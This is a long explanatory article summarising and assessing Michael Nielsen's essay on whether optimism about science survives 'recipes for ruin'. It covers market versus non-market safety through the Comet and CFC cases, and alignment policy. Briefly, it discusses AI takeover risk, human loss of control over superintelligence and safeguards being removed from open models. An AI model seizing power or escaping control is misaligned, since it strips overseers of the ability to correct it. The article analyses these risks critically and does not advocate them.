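# Michael Nielsen's essay "How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?"

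## What does the essay argue, and what danger does it start from?

Michael Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) is a book-length online essay about whether humanity can survive the technologies it invents. Nielsen expects that scientists will one day discover cheap and simple ways to cause mass destruction, and that very capable AI will make this happen sooner. He thinks optimism is still possible if society learns to provide kinds of safety that companies have no short-term commercial reason to provide, and keeps doing so as technology grows more powerful.

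### A scientist's doubts about science

Nielsen is a physicist who has spent most of his career trying to speed science up. With Isaac Chuang he wrote *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information* (2000), the standard textbook on quantum computing. He argued for open science in *Reinventing Discovery* (2011), and his free online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* (2015) had drawn seven million users by 2023. Looking back on this work in *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests*, Nielsen (2023) wrote that he had begun to question whether accelerating science was a good idea.

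Nielsen now works at the Astera Institute, a research organisation whose motto is "The future, faster". In *Which Future?*, a talk he gave there, Nielsen (2026) recalled taking part in OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015, then giving up work on neural networks and declining any further involvement. The field excited him, but he kept feeling that its long-run effects might be terrible.

The essay grew out of that conflict, which he describes as sometimes "gut-wrenching". He had considered changing careers, becoming an anti-AI activist and taking his neural networks textbook offline. These steps seemed short-sighted and reflexive to him because he had not yet worked through the underlying questions. He had been working through them in published notes since 2023, and the essay draws those notes together. His friend and colleague Catherine Olsson prompted its central question of whether someone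 who believes the worst discoveries are likely can still be an optimist. The essay first sets out the danger, then describes possible futures far richer than the present, and finally discusses how a civilisation could supply enough safety to reach them.

Nielsen defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can quickly learn nearly all human intellectual tasks, such as composing, editing a magazine or repairing a car, about as well as an intelligent person, or better. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would quickly learn to do nearly all such tasks far better than people, except those, like noughts and crosses, that people already do almost as well as possible. An existential risk is a threat that could plausibly kill every human being. In 2024, Nielsen's "weakly-held guess" was that ASI was one to three decades away, with a considerable chance that it would arrive earlier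 or later than that. He said his argument did not depend on the date or on whether today's language models lead to ASI. He was writing about a time when ASI exists "by assumption".

### Power in ordinary hands

Nielsen introduces the danger with a sketched graph, under the heading "science and technology as a force democratizing Armageddon". As people understand the world more deeply, they build more powerful technologies, which give ordinary individuals and small groups more capacity to change the world, for good or harm. He draws the helpful capacity as a rising curve and the harmful capacity as a falling one. A horizontal line below them marks the level at which one person or a small group could do catastrophic damage to humanity. The question is whether the harmful curve ever reaches that line.

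So far, the harm done by individuals and small groups has stayed well short of threatening the human species. Anders Behring Breivik murdered 77 people in Norway. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult of the 1980s and 1990s, sought weapons that would kill nearly everyone, but failed. Nielsen thinks the same search would be far easier today. He does not treat the graph as a measurement, and in 2026 he described such pictures as "heuristic intuition pumps, not rigorous models".

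Nielsen doubts that people can climb the helpful curve and keep off the harmful one. He draws his reason from the mathematician John von Neumann's 1955 essay "Can We Survive Technology?", which he quotes at length. Von Neumann argued that the techniques that create dangers are themselves useful, or so close to useful ones that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". He was thinking mostly of nuclear weapons and control of the climate, but he meant the point generally. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to semiconductors and much of molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons. Von Neumann blamed the crisis on speed and scale, since new techniques now affected the whole earth and no fresh territory remained to absorb the disruption. He offered no cure, only "patience, flexibility, intelligence". Nielsen accepts the diagnosis, but later grants that whether deep understanding yields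 more good than harm is an empirical question about our particular universe.

Nielsen calls a technology beyond the catastrophic line a "recipe for ruin", a simple, inexpensive procedure that an individual or small group of ordinary education and means could use to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but he names engineered pandemics and self-replicating nanomachines as candidates. The phrase goes back to *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023), where he imagined asking an all-knowing oracle whether a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare could build a device that destroys the world. He uses the oracle to split a heated argument into two calmer questions. The first is whether such a recipe exists, which depends on physics and present human capabilities, not on AI. The second is whether an ASI could find it. Human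 knowledge falls so far short of complete knowledge that an ASI might speed science up enormously and still miss the recipe. His intuition is pessimistic on both questions.

Some people doubt that recipes for ruin exist because nature would have stumbled on them already. For example, the oceans have shuffled water molecules for billions of years without producing ice-nine, the fictional ice in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that stays solid at room temperature and freezes any water it touches. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, replied that chance explores only an infinitesimal share of the possible arrangements, whereas a designer who understands the material can search directly for the dangerous ones. Nature has also come close to ruin. About 2.4 billion years ago, microbes that had evolved modern photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen and very probably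 poisoned much of the life around them. Nielsen's reply shows that the absence of accidents is weak evidence against recipes for ruin, but it doesn't make their existence more likely.

How dangerous a recipe is also depends on its surroundings. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that has immunity, and missiles are less of a threat if a working missile shield already exists. But some recipes might defeat any defence people could invent. Nielsen calls these recipes dominant. His extreme example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he considers logically possible but implausible. A self-replicating "grey goo" worries him more. The only protection against a dominant recipe would be to avoid the branches of science that lead to it.

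The philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a similar idea in 2019 in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball stands for a technology that destroys the civilisation that draws it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, preventive policing and global governance are weak, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy everything even if they suffered greatly for it.

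Nielsen thinks the paper is excellent but finds the urn image misleading. He thinks "recipes for ruin" captures the issue better, though he admits that people naturally favour their own coinages and that balls, unlike recipes, can come in shades of grey. Both images also wrongly suggest that the danger lies in the technology alone. The urn also implies that invention is a blind draw, whereas Nielsen holds that the space of possible technologies is so vast that most will never be discovered, so institutions can substantially influence what gets explored. By 2026 he preferred to ask how vulnerable the world is, which is a matter of degree and changes with technology and institutions.

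### Four centuries of growing safety

People are in much less danger than their ancestors were, which is the opposite of what we would expect if individuals have been gaining power to harm for centuries. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) listed lower murder rates, less disease and malnutrition, and even a gradual drop in warfare, citing the psychologist Steven Pinker. He said he did not know how to reconcile this record with his graph.

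Eleven months later, Nielsen had turned the difficulty into a second model, which he half-jokingly named after the song "Kumbaya". In this model, cooperation, empathy, shared norms and institutions have grown fast enough over the past four centuries to outweigh the dangers of individual power, so a person's effective ability to do harm has stayed roughly level. Nielsen compares this change to the ancient transition from competing single cells to multicellular organisms. On this view, a society supplies safety and can supply too little of it.

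The two models conflict less than they seem to, because murder rates measure ordinary harm, while the graph concerns the worst that someone could do. Nielsen observes that the world only barely escaped large-scale nuclear war during the nuclear build-up from the 1940s to the 1980s. The long decline in everyday violence did not reflect that danger. The decline is good evidence that institutions learn, but weak evidence about a catastrophe that nobody would survive to learn from.

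Learning also takes time. Nielsen expects ASI to abruptly speed up the growth of harmful capabilities, so that machine research produces threats faster than politics can produce laws and treaties. He writes that without ASI on the horizon, he would probably leave the worry to future generations. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) says the "best skeptical response of all" is that humanity will go on adapting as problems appear, through law enforcement, control of equipment and whatever else works, and will have ASI to help. He replies that this assumes capabilities will improve slowly enough for institutions to keep up. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US naval academy, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. The example shows how badly a technical expert can misjudge a sudden advance, but it is weaker support for the claim that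 institutions will fail, since the treaties that have helped contain nuclear weapons came after the surprise.

Nielsen treats the loss of human control over machines, the subject of much public argument about ASI, as one case of a wider problem. The danger lies in how much power an ASI confers, on its user or on itself, so even one that did exactly as its operator wished could do enormous damage if the operator were Vladimir Putin or Aum Shinrikyo. In his 2023 notes, Nielsen argued that if a malevolent ASI could use some capability to take over the world, a person with an obedient ASI could probably put the same capability to very damaging use. Doubting that machines will rebel is therefore not enough to show that ASI is safe. Technical alignment, which means making an AI system follow its user's intent and some shared standard of acceptable conduct, does not remove the danger by itself either.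 Control is still part of the remedy, because a society that can control its ASIs can at least decide who may use them.

### A premise that rests on intuition

Sceptics ask for a concrete scenario, and Nielsen gives three reasons why they are unlikely to get a satisfying one. He calls them persuasion paradoxes:

- A detailed and convincing route to extinction would be the most direct argument for the risk, but publishing it would help someone to follow it.
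- A sufficiently strong argument would move people to act, and so would tend to avert the disaster it predicted.
- Any route that people can now describe in detail needs no superhuman intelligence to discover, so it cannot show what an ASI might find.

These obstacles hamper arguments against the risk as well as for it, and Nielsen says they exist whether the worries are "well-founded or total baloney". They explain why evidence is scarce but don't supply any, and someone could use them just as well to defend a baseless fear. Warnings also don't reliably prevent what they warn of. Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein brought President Roosevelt detailed claims about nuclear fission, and the United States built the bomb. Nielsen suspects that early warnings about AI inspired some founders of today's leading AI companies.

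Nielsen writes that it is reasonable to demand a detailed argument for a claimed threat instead of "intuition from a subculture", and he cites Szilard and Einstein as people who provided one. He does not provide one himself, because doing so "would require conveying an entire culture". Instead, he assumes that ASI will probably hasten the discovery of recipes for ruin, including dominant ones, and warns that readers who cannot accept this even for the sake of argument will find little of interest in the rest of the essay.

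Nielsen suggests that training explains much of the disagreement. Physicists and chemists know how often matter has behaved in unexpected ways, from superconductivity to chain reactions, while economists have little feeling for such hidden potential. Physicists, in turn, often have poor intuitions about scarcity. This may well explain why the two groups differ, but it doesn't show which is right, and people from a field full of surprises could overestimate the chance of another. In 2023 Nielsen admitted that the situation was not "terribly satisfactory". He has nonetheless grown more confident that recipes for ruin will be found. In the essay he called their discovery "likely" if existing institutions continue as they are, and by February 2026 he thought it "very likely" that ASI would uncover them.

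A more substantial objection is that ASI, however intelligent, would not supply what science is short of. Experiments take time and apparatus costs money, so an army of super-Einsteins might help surprisingly little. Nielsen takes this seriously and sorts the limits into three barriers. Some problems are intellectually hard even for an ASI, especially those whose answers are easy to check but hard to find. Others need resources. Clever physicists still had to build a vast accelerator to discover the Higgs boson. The rest need observation because they concern accidents of history. Even with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power, an ASI could not learn that human bodies are built out of DNA without observation.

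Thinking can discover the most where accurate theories already exist. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key, was implicit in existing ideas about computing before anyone thought of it. Nielsen expects present theories to contain many more such discoveries, and he sees AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a sign that AI is close to finding them. Evidence can also reveal more than people assume. When Nielsen remarked on Twitter that a superintelligence in 1800 could not have arrived at nuclear weapons by thinking, the writer Gwern Branwen answered that the unexplained power of the sun was reason enough to take the possibility of large explosions seriously. Robots can also gather data faster than people can. Nielsen concludes that ASI will remove many of today's bottlenecks and then run into new ones.

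That makes a fast but uneven acceleration plausible, but leaves open whether any recipe for ruin lies in the fast part. Many regard engineered disease as the most imminent threat, and it belongs to biology, where Nielsen says historical accident matters a great deal. Slow experiments may delay that threat, but they also delay vaccines and drugs.

### The Alignment Problem, restated

Even if useful and dangerous knowledge arrive together, people can try to influence the order in which technologies appear. In 2002 Bostrom called slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones "differential technological development". It makes sense even if every possible invention will come eventually, because a defence is more useful if it arrives before the weapon. Bostrom doubted that a ban could ever be complete. Nielsen thought him too dismissive, and compared a partial ban to the locks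 on his house, which would not stop a determined burglar but are still worth having.

Sorting technologies into dangerous and protective is hard. A missile shield is defensive unless it makes its owner more willing to strike first, and a vaccine is protective unless a government denies it to some group. Bostrom's 2002 paper recommended getting superintelligence early to help against dangerous nanotechnology, but Nielsen suspects that few people would now consider superintelligence protective. Flame-retardant building materials are easy to classify, but it is often very hard to classify new technologies by their long-run effects, which the concept is meant to guide. In January 2024 Nielsen wondered whether the category was defined well enough to be useful, and called for regular re-evaluation by independent and diverse judges. By December he had kept the category and left its terms loose,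 arguing that definitions improve as people apply them to real cases.

AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean building systems that respect human values or interests. Nielsen objects that aligning one system does nothing about systems built by others, including enemies. He therefore applies the term to society as a whole. His broader Alignment Problem is how to get a civilisation to practise differential technological development while keeping liberal values. He considered a version in which society "absolutely" prioritised protective technology, but decided against it because he foresaw a slide into a culture that put safety before everything, to its own long-run harm.

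Technical alignment becomes one part of this problem, alongside pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change. No civilisation solves the problem permanently, because each powerful new technology raises it again. Nielsen argues that even a society of ASIs that had wiped out humanity would face it, since its members could still turn on one another. Defining the problem so broadly makes it hard for a civilisation to tell how well it is doing when its members disagree about which technologies protect them. For firmer evidence, he looks at how societies have supplied safety so far, starting with the kinds that markets provide on their own and the kinds they neglect.

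## What do its historical cases show about how safety gets supplied?

Nielsen's historical cases all involve what he calls a safety loop, in which people notice or anticipate a harm and then correct its cause. Sometimes the market drives this loop. An airline whose planes crash loses passengers, so airlines and aircraft makers have a strong short-term incentive to prevent crashes. Nielsen calls the result market-supplied safety. Companies often provide it before anyone is harmed because they can foresee the lost sales. They have no such incentive to provide non-market safety, so people have to arrange it in other ways, such as through laws, treaties or inspectorates.

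Nielsen uses this distinction to argue that markets supply safety well when the buyer suffers the harm immediately and visibly, and badly when the harm takes decades to appear, is hard to measure, or is spread thinly across many people. Economists would call most of these failures externalities, meaning costs that a transaction imposes on people outside it. Nielsen thinks the term is too narrow, since a product can also harm its buyers too slowly for them to notice, as added sugar does, or erode norms that nobody owns.

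The claim matters to his argument because he expects many of the dangers of ASI to become apparent slowly and to be shared by everyone. He gives a paragraph each to his two fullest examples, an airliner and a refrigerant, and both histories are more complicated than he presents them.

### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet was the world's first commercial jet airliner. According to the essay, three Comets crashed in the first year, sales never recovered and the aircraft was discontinued, while other manufacturers paid close attention and built safer jets. Nielsen calls the crashes a tragedy and the market's rapid adaptation healthy.

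BOAC, Britain's state-owned overseas airline, began flying passengers in the Comet on 2 May 1952. The accidents that shaped the aircraft's reputation happened over the next two years.

| Date | Place | What happened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October 1952 | Rome | Failed to take off and overran the runway | 0 |
| 3 March 1953 | Karachi | Crashed on take-off during a delivery flight | 11 |
| 2 May 1953 | Near Calcutta | Broke up in a thunderstorm | 43 |
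| 10 January 1954 | Off Elba | Broke up in the air | 35 |
| 8 April 1954 | Off Naples | Broke up in the air | 21 |

The essay's count of Comet accidents is right only if it includes the one in Rome, where everyone survived, and the one in Calcutta, which happened on the anniversary of the first passenger flight. In his 2026 talk, Nielsen changed the claim to three fatal mid-air disintegrations in the first year, which is wrong because two of the three happened in 1954. He also blamed the Comet's square windows, but added a correction in March 2026 after a reader told him this was a myth based on a misreading of the accident report.

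The dates show how slowly people learned from the crashes. After the Elba crash, BOAC grounded its Comets. Engineers could not find the cause, so they made a long list of precautionary changes, and flights resumed on 23 March 1954. The Naples crash came sixteen days later, and the government then withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness. The Royal Navy raised wreckage from the seabed off Elba, and the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, put a whole Comet in a tank of water and pumped the cabin pressure up and down to imitate repeated flights. The cabin split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, which pointed to metal fatigue. De Havilland had put a section of cabin through many more cycles without trouble, but it had already overloaded that section in another test, which had strengthened the metal against fatigue and hidden the weakness. A public court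 of inquiry under Lord Cohen reported in 1955, and rival manufacturers could read its findings.

The Comet meets Nielsen's conditions almost perfectly. The harm was immediate, visible and borne by the customers, and de Havilland had strong commercial reasons to stop it. But the company didn't know what to fix, and that knowledge came from a navy, a state laboratory and a public inquiry. Nielsen does allow that markets often get "a regulatory assist", though in this case public bodies did most of the diagnosis.

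The essay's word "discontinued" is also only half right. The first Comets never returned to airline service, but de Havilland redesigned the aircraft, and in October 1958 the Comet 4 began the first transatlantic jet passenger service, about three weeks before Pan Am's Boeing 707. Airlines flew Comets until 1980. The essay is right about sales, because Boeing and Douglas had larger jets ready by the late 1950s and took most of the orders.

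Aviation has since become Nielsen's model of safety supplied by the market. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen roughly fiftyfold in fifty years. Nielsen once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what single change he would make if he could make any. He chose rear-facing seats, which are very slightly safer but which passengers hate. Nielsen takes this as a sign of strong market demand for safety, presumably because so little remained to fix. The answer also shows that this demand has limits, even where passengers bear the risk themselves.

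### From ammonia to the ozone hole

With chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the market at first succeeded in supplying safety. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, who worked for General Motors, developed CFCs as a non-flammable, non-toxic refrigerant, and manufacturers switched. Midgley had earlier introduced lead into petrol, and Nielsen half-seriously proposes an anti-prize in his name for the inventors who have done civilisation the most damage.

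CFCs created a new danger that people couldn't see. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone, the gas that screens out most of the sun's ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC aerosol sprays in 1978. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to cuts. Two months later British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and later revisions required a complete phase-out.

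Nielsen is especially interested in DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs. It could have fought the treaty, but "after some dithering" it supported the switch to substitutes, which it had started looking for more than ten years earlier. He credits the company with foresight, though the record is less flattering. DuPont began its search in the mid-1970s, when regulation seemed likely, and largely shelved it around 1980, after that prospect had faded. It came out for international limits in 1986, but in early March 1988, after the treaty had been signed, its chairman still told US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month a scientific panel reported ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

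Substitutes cost more than CFCs, so few customers would have bought them while CFCs remained legal. The prospect of a ban created the market that DuPont then prepared to enter. This still supports Nielsen's point that a treaty is easier to achieve when a powerful company can profit from it, but DuPont's commercial interest mostly followed the politics.

The Protocol restricted the harmful chemicals and let companies choose replacements, so the essay is also wrong to say it "mandated a worldwide switch from CFCs to HFCs". The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) explains that industry moved first to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which the Protocol later phased out as well, and also to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. This was the second time a replacement had solved the problem people were trying to fix while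 worsening another they were not considering. In 2016 governments agreed the Kigali Amendment, which cuts HFCs in stages. The Commission cites an estimate that this will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100, and the UN's World Meteorological Organization (WMO) counts 164 parties that have ratified it.

Every country has ratified the Protocol, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Since about 2000, ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by around a third relative to their levels before the hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The last full official assessment, in 2022, projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies stay in place. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists an executive summary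 of the next assessment, and the full report is due at the end of 2026.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a peak ozone deficit more than 25 per cent below the 1990–2010 average. But the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) attributes this to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds around the Antarctic, and adds that the hole would have been larger without international cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals.

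A more lasting worry is that the treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products. Negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) show in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that these emissions are holding recovery back. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these chemicals and space debris could delay it by up to a decade. Thirty-nine years after Montreal, people are still finding faults in what may be the best safety loop any group of governments has built, and they can fix them only because scientists keep measuring the ozone.

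### Cases that stretch the rule

In two of the essay's shorter cases, asbestos and leaded petrol, the market rewarded a visible benefit but had no way to account for the harm. Builders bought asbestos partly as fireproofing, and the cancers it caused appeared decades later, often in workers who had never chosen to buy it. Leaded petrol gave the driver a smoother engine but put lead into everybody's air.

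Seat belts fit Nielsen's rule badly. A car crash is immediate and visible, and it often injures the person who bought the car, yet Nielsen says that many car companies long opposed seat-belt laws. The rule leaves out that buyers must evidently also believe the risk applies to them and be willing to pay to reduce it.

Nielsen says he only partly understands why acid rain has faded as a concern. One reason, in the United States, was a 1990 law that capped sulphur dioxide from power stations and let their owners trade permits, so that a company could make money by polluting less. Here the state worked through the market by creating something new to trade. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty, in force since 1970, deals with a danger that lies mostly outside ordinary markets. It has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but nine states now have them and the threat remains.

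Nielsen thinks the successes show that people respond better when they jointly expect a worse threat. He stresses that people have to build this shared expectation. Climate change fits the pattern poorly, because serious harm is widely expected and yet he calls the response insufficient. The ozone problem also had a small number of manufacturers, workable substitutes and a quantity that instruments could track. Those advantages may explain the success in addressing it at least as well as the scale of the fear does.

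In 2026 Nielsen added an example that he seems to find more instructive than any of these. He said in his talk that societies handle fire by making the rest of the world safer, with fire-resistant materials, building codes, alarms and fire brigades, rather than by making matches "aligned". In the United States this cost more than $300 billion in 2014. In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, the note that he put in place of his textbook that November, Nielsen (2026) compares the one-cent cost of a match with the hundreds of billions of dollars a year spent defending against it.

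The comparison is vivid but somewhat loose. The $300 billion comes from a study of the total cost of fire, which includes fire damage as well as spending on prevention, and matches start only some of those fires. Societies have also made the source of the flame safer. Safety matches light only on a prepared surface, and American law has required child-resistant lighters since 1994. Such measures help a great deal against accidents but hardly at all against arson, which is close to Nielsen's view of making individual AI systems safe. The deeper difference is that a fire eventually runs out of fuel. After cities burned, the survivors wrote stricter building codes, but a recipe for ruin might leave no survivors.

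### Does the record carry over to ASI?

In *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future*, a post on the philosophy blog Digressions and Impressions, nescio13 (2026) admires Nielsen's account of the danger but regrets the contrast he builds it on. nescio13 argues that much of the safety markets seem to supply actually comes from legal, technical and political institutions that have learned to put the cost of a harm on whoever can prevent it. Certifying aircraft, investigating crashes and legislating for better designs are separate tasks, and somebody had to organise each one.

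The Comet supports this, and so do British roads. In 1931 Britain abolished its speed limits for cars. John Q (2026), in *The red flag (not that one)*, reports that by 1934 cars were killing more than 7,000 people a year, about 70 per cent of them pedestrians and cyclists, in a country where barely a tenth of households owned a car. In 1935 Britain introduced a 30 mph limit in built-up areas, and this time the police enforced it, issuing more than 75,000 fines in the first calendar year. Deaths fell by over 10 per cent in the first year, though compulsory driving tests also arrived in 1935, so the limit cannot account for the whole fall. The deaths had been immediate and visible, but most of the people killed were not drivers, and it took a law to make speeding expensive for those who were.

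This objection changes Nielsen's distinction more than it refutes it. Whether a safety measure is profitable depends on who is liable, what inspectors check and what the public knows, so a measure can be non-market safety in one decade and supplied by the market in the next. Nielsen accepts that changing the market could lead it to provide safety it now neglects. But his rule then describes a society's institutions as much as types of harm. Aviation safety looks like a market success because several generations of public bodies made it one, and anyone who expects the market to do the same for ASI is counting on institutions that mostly do not exist yet.

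The record also has a bias that checking cannot remove, because only survivors can look back on it. Von Neumann wrote that humanity "seems to have a congenital ability to come through", and Nielsen calls last-minute safety "wildly successful through history". But if humanity's chances had been 10 per cent rather than 99 per cent, far fewer possible histories would contain survivors, and those survivors would still find that their species had survived every past danger.

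In his 2026 material, Nielsen contrasts two predictions about thermonuclear explosions. In 1946 physicists correctly calculated that such an explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of its lithium isotopes would be inert. Nielsen says he is glad the mistake was about the lithium and not the atmosphere. He also credits two Soviet officers, Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, with each single-handedly preventing a full-scale nuclear exchange. These near misses are better evidence of the margin of safety than survival itself, and they suggest that it was thin.

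The bias applies only to dangers that would have left few or no survivors. If governments had ignored the ozone hole, plenty of people would still have been alive to record the failure, as they were for asbestos and lead. The ordinary cases and the long decline in violence are therefore fair evidence, except about dangers that societies must avoid the first time. The closest precedent for those is the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed before scientists had firmly established the hole's cause, though the hole had already frightened people.

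Nielsen's most direct challenge to his own record came later and concerns speed. The 2024 essay raises the matter only in general terms, and the talk of early 2026 includes the possibility of ASI finding threats "ten or a hundred or more times faster". The full thought experiment first appears in the November 2026 note. In it, ASI makes technology advance a hundred times faster while social progress and social defences keep their old pace. Nielsen imagines all the technological problems of the 20th century arriving in 1901, including atomic and hydrogen bombs, intercontinental missiles, chemical and biological weapons, the ozone hole, acid rain and climate change, with an equally hard set arriving in 1902, another in 1903, and so on. He believes such a world would have become extraordinarily unstable and eventually liable to collapse.

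The history of CFCs illustrates the mismatch between the speed of invention and the speed of diplomacy. Forty-six years passed between Midgley's refrigerant and Molina and Rowland's warning, and another thirteen between the warning and the Montreal Protocol. If science and technology moved a hundred times faster, the first interval would shrink to less than six months. If diplomacy still took thirteen years, inventors would make as much progress in that time as they would have made in 1,300 years at the old rate.

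Some dangers on Nielsen's list, however, would still have taken decades to develop. Someone could have invented CFCs in 1901, but the ozone hole needed decades of emissions from millions of refrigerators and spray cans, and climate change needs a long accumulation of carbon dioxide. For dangers like these, faster science would bring the warning forward by more than the damage. Bombs and pathogens don't need such a long build-up, so the thought experiment is most convincing for weapons. It also depends heavily on the assumption that defences gain nothing from the speed-up. Nielsen concedes that the century's wonders would have arrived all at once too, and these would have included the instruments that detect trace gases and the satellites that map ozone, though treaties would be harder to speed up.

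nescio13 gives a more hopeful reply, which is that societies did handle several of these dangers at the same time, and did so across deep political and ideological divisions. The dates support this. Between September 1987 and January 1993 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a US–Soviet treaty abolishing a whole class of nuclear missiles, a framework convention on climate change and a ban on chemical weapons, while the United States passed its acid rain law. Different ministries and different experts worked on each, so one negotiation did not have to wait for another.

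That shows societies can deal with several dangers at once, which the thought experiment tends to obscure, but not that they can do so quickly, since each of those agreements depended on many years of research, campaigning or failed talks. nescio13 also thinks it helped that a few imperial superpowers, in which science had high status, could tell other countries what to do. nescio13 worries that in 2026 the United States, the power best placed to do that now, has leaders who are invested in the leading companies.

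## What does the argument mean for AI policy?

Institutions take years to build, so many people who worry about AI have turned to technical alignment, which tries to make the machines themselves safe. Nielsen compares its two halves to requirements for a car, which should go where the driver steers it and should not be too loud, dirty or fast for everyone else. He thinks technical alignment is at most a small part of making ASI safe, and that on its own it probably makes the problem worse. He then sketches two policies for the rest of the problem, a tax on dangerous AI and a kind of surveillance that would leave people free.

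### Why well-behaved AI may not be enough

The case against relying on technical alignment has five steps:

1. Alignment makes AI systems more attractive to customers, governments and the press, which brings in money and speeds up development.
2. Know-how spreads and costs fall, so other people can soon build cheaply what one company first built at great expense.
3. Some of those people will want systems with very different values or with no restraints, so unaligned systems follow the aligned ones.
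4. Safety depends on the surrounding world as well as on the system.
5. Alignment work therefore brings dangerous capabilities closer, and helps only if laws, defences and institutions improve about as fast.

For the first step, Nielsen cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. The safety researcher Paul Christiano began developing it in the mid-2010s. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, and this technique made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history, which helped to set off the race towards ASI. The example is good evidence that alignment work helps products sell, but weaker evidence about how much it speeds up the race, because nobody knows how much later the race would have started without it. Christiano defended the work in a 2023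 essay.

The second step has the most evidence. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, people thought it was huge and very expensive, but four years later many freely available models were far better. Nielsen attributes this more to people spreading what they know than to published files. California law lets employees leave for a competitor, and in San Francisco the staff of rival AI companies live together, date each other and talk at parties. He therefore expects that a ban on open models would not delay the spread of AI capabilities for long.

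Newer evidence supports Nielsen on cost and suggests another way for AI capabilities to spread. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses are adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. It also concluded that much of China's apparent progress relies on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, a rival can learn from a model without hiring anyone who built it. We can only guess whether ASI would become cheap in the same way.

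People have already removed the safeguards from openly released models. Nielsen expects this to continue because understanding reality as deeply as possible is a clear target for a builder, while acceptable behaviour is a standard that people dispute and keep changing. He doubts that armed forces would accept a system that withholds dangerous truths. They would still want to control the system, though, since a weapon that ignores its operator is useless to them. The more likely result is many systems aligned with people who are in conflict with each other, which is dangerous enough to support his argument.

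The fourth step is a claim about what safety means, which experiments can't settle. Nielsen's comparison with fire makes it plausible, since most of the protection against fire lies outside the match. The conclusion then depends on how fast the market and governance each move. At present, alignment work speeds up the market, which pushes governance to catch up. Nielsen would like progress in governance to set the pace for the market instead.

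### How a field can be captured honestly

Many people inside the AI companies believe that the important safety work happens there. Nielsen uses invented numbers to explain how they could be sincere and still mistaken. Suppose 10,000 people work on safety, all honestly, and 1,000 of them happen to work on things that suit the companies. If the companies hire 300 people, they will hire them from that 1,000. Those 300 get salaries, colleagues and prestige, while the 9,000 whose work doesn't suit the companies struggle for money and time. Newcomers notice which topics lead to jobs. After some years, the field looks as if it has concluded that the companies' kind of safety matters most, although nobody has lied or changed their mind.

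The illustration shows how companies could capture a field through hiring, but not how much harm this would do. If the companies mostly want the work the world most needs, their hiring does little damage. Charities and governments also hire people whose interests suit them, so the same suspicion applies to the safety work they fund.

Nielsen thinks growth worsens the companies' selection of safety work. The fastest-growing companies will dominate, so staff and budget will tend to shift toward safety work that helps growth and away from work that slows it, whatever the chief executive intends.

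### The 2025 version and its critics

Nielsen made this criticism more sharply in an April 2025 talk, *ASI existential risk: reconsidering alignment as a goal*. In a postscript that June, he compared alignment research to a swimmer with weak arms who hopes to reach the Olympics. Stronger arms will help, but a swimmer who trains nothing else ends up with big biceps and a poor stroke. He argued that alignment is likewise a subsidiary goal that people have mistaken for the main one. He wrote that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had probably made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, and that he had never so desperately hoped to be wrong. He advised asking whether work makes the AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society.

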